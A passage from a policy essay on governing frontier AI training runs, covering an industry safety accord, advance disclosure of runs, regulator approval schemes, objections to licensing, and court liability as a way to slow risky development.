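3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

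The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

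The accord could make it more likely that someone notices a violation, but it imposes no fine for one. It also matters who notices, because in the two-company example B has to learn that A has cheated before it can respond. An auditor who reports to A's board does not tell B. If the auditors published even a short finding on whether each company had kept its commitments, the signatories would have more reason to trust one another.

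### Disclosing a run before it starts

The law could also require developers to announce large training runs in advance. The EU already requires notice of some runs, but American law does not. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, by MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, criticises a Senate bill for not requiring such notice. MIRI argues that without disclosure before training and before internal use, the government cannot confidently know what companies are creating. Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would cover any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill combines transparency reports, incident reports and independent audits with an emergency power for the government.

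A useful disclosure would include the planned compute, a forecast of the model's capability with a probability attached, and the conditions under which the company would stop. Filing the stopping rule with a date would make it hard for the company to weaken the rule unnoticed. If the model then exceeded the forecast, officials would know and could ask what the company did about it.

Someone also has to check that companies report all their runs. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) suggests that auditors of the largest data centres receive anonymised reports of how customers use the chips. In one version, an auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about its work.

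In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they divide all their computing and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its computing for capability research and 19 per cent for serving customers. They also propose capping the share for capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

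Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that limits on inputs such as compute are fairly easy to game. For example, a company could report computing as serving customers and then train its next model on the output. Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure separately lists how much of the customer computing produced training data, which would expose this trick, but auditors would have to keep looking for others.

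Disclosure can also make a race worse. If B learns that in March A will start a run ten times the size of its last one, B may hurry to start in February. To limit this, a government could receive the details in confidence and publish only the company's stopping conditions and the fact that a run above a certain size has begun. The public would then know what the company had promised without learning its technical plans. B could still react to the announcement, but it would know less about A's run.

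### Permission before training

Disclosure leaves the company to decide whether to proceed, whereas an approval scheme lets a regulator refuse a training run. This addresses time inconsistency directly because the executives who want to continue no longer make the final decision.

Belfield describes how such a scheme could grow out of disclosure. Companies would first notify the government of planned frontier training runs. Later they would have to submit a safety case for each run, like those required for building nuclear power plants. It would cover expected capabilities, information security and testing plans. Eventually each run might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments already do. A company that refused to take part would lose access to large numbers of advanced chips.

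*Certified Safe* proposes aircraft-style licensing for large training runs. Each run would need a Training Authorization that records the capability forecast and the agreed safety and security measures. While monitoring the training, the regulator would list the requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could not legally deploy the model until it passed those tests.

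The regulator could hold the developer to its forecast of how much the model's capability will grow. If a checkpoint did much better than the authorisation allowed for, the run would stop until the developer had explained why. A developer might give a high estimate to avoid being stopped, but the regulator could then require stronger security from the first day, which would give the developer a reason to estimate honestly.

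Amodei's proposals of November 2026 are less strict. His essay lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. The requirements that Lifland quotes include a risk assessment at the start of training and testing by government agencies or organisations they license. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Lifland's group estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months.

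The government's power to block dangerous training would be a veto, not a licence, which matters if the regulator is slow.

| Proposal | What the developer does before training | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield, final stage | Submits a safety case and waits for approval | The run cannot start |
| *Certified Safe* | Obtains a Training Authorization | The run cannot start |
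| Amodei | Assesses the risks itself | The run goes ahead |

American drug regulation shows how a veto can go wrong. *Certified Safe* recounts that a toxic medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, and Congress passed a law the next year requiring companies to submit evidence of safety. But the Food and Drug Administration had only 60 days to object to an unsafe drug. Congress didn't give the agency more time, or the power to require trials of whether drugs worked, until 1962, after another drug disaster.

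### The case against approval

How well an approval scheme works depends on the officials who run it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposed federal framework in which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline, so the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staff and tools.

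The workload should be manageable, though, at perhaps ten applications a year. The institute counts about five frontier companies, and Belfield expects each to do frontier runs only once or twice a year. It would be harder to hire people who can find flaws in applications written by some of the best-paid engineers in the world. If a run can't start without approval, a delay at least holds up the company's run, which gives the company a reason to help the regulator finish.

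Secrecy is already a problem. ARI, a policy group in Washington, writes that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a White House meeting with the largest AI companies in August produced a voluntary framework whose rules the government kept private. Companies cannot plan for a standard they haven't seen, and the public cannot tell whether officials are applying it fairly. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. A law with published criteria would improve on current practice, although it would not end disputes over particular models.

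Smaller developers complained about the August framework, and requiring approval could also protect large companies from competition. Karpf thinks Amodei's whole plan would do this, since it would require every company to adopt practices that Anthropic already has. A high compute threshold would partly address the objection, because start-ups that can't afford a frontier training run wouldn't need approval for one, and for companies that can, the paperwork would be a small part of the cost. But a company trying to enter the frontier would still face officials whose experience came from the established companies and who might later work for them.

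Foreign developers would not need the regulator's permission. If an American regulator stopped a training run for a year and a Chinese company trained an equally dangerous model, the public would have gained little safety. How much this matters depends on the size of America's lead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions and that America has other ways to slow China down. Belfield would encourage other countries to regulate by exporting advanced chips only to those with a certified system of regulation. This would have little effect on a country that could make its own advanced chips.

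A more basic difficulty is that capability forecasts are weak. On the hacking test from the earlier example, the invented company's two curves predict 51 and 144 correct answers out of 200 at 10²⁶ FLOP, a tenth of the way through its run. An authorisation that allowed any score up to 144 would let the run continue even if the model were far ahead of the lower curve. One that stopped the run at 51 would stop it whenever the higher curve was right, which the company thought about 30 per cent likely.

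Amodei has described a similar problem with legislation. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the worst dangers. Anthropic supported transparency instead. By June 2026, it was proposing a law that would require developers to test for biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and other defined dangers, and would give an agency the authority to act on the results (Anthropic, 2026).

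A regulator need not rely on the forecast alone, because it can inspect the data centre's security, the testing schedule and the arrangements for halting training before a run. It would then use the forecast to decide how strict the requirements for these should be. A 30 per cent chance of passing a dangerous threshold is high enough to require strong security in advance. Lifland's group prefers caps on research compute to safety cases, because a regulator can measure compute without first determining whether a model is safe. Leicht favours combining limits on resources, safety requirements and limits on the pace of progress.

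Regulators will still make mistakes. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks that regulating AI too much would do minuscule harm compared with regulating it too little. This is persuasive for a run with a real chance of causing a catastrophe, because the company can restart a stopped run but nobody can undo the catastrophe. It is less persuasive as a reason to stop runs indiscriminately, since a regulator that often blocked harmless models could lose the political support it needed to block a dangerous one. Leicht adds a practical reason to design a scheme now, which is that politicians alarmed by the speed of AI may simply shut down a company or two if nobody has yet worked out a careful method.

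### Taking the decision away from companies

Karpf argues that companies should not set the pace of AI. He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it comes second to Anthropic's commercial ambitions, and he expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause supports that prediction. Its November 2026 delay is some evidence against it, since the company accepted a disadvantage that no law required. Time inconsistency supports Karpf's conclusion better than doubts about motives do, because even sincere executives face stronger pressure later than when they made the promise.

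Governments can also influence the decision through the courts, without approving each run. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who said the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause. In the example of the $60 billion accident, the company carried on because it expected to pay only a third of the damage. If it expected to pay more than two-thirds, its expected loss would exceed the $2 billion gain from continuing, and it would pause without any regulator having to understand its model.

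California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times report *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the state wins, other developers will have a financial reason to secure their tests before running them.

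Liability works poorly for the largest dangers. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so once the damage exceeds that amount, a worse catastrophe costs it nothing extra. Courts usually act after the harm, and a lawsuit can outlast several generations of models. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with AI legislation, but he considers liability insufficient without regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, because a company's incentives under liability do not match the public's interest.

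Lawsuits that depend on what a company could foresee can discourage it from making forecasts. If a developer writes down a 13 per cent chance that its model will be able to break into well-defended networks, and the model later does so, the plaintiff will use that document in court. The company's lawyers may advise against making the forecast. A law requiring every developer to file a forecast would remove that option. Courts could also treat a serious forecast, followed by suitable precautions, as evidence of reasonable care.
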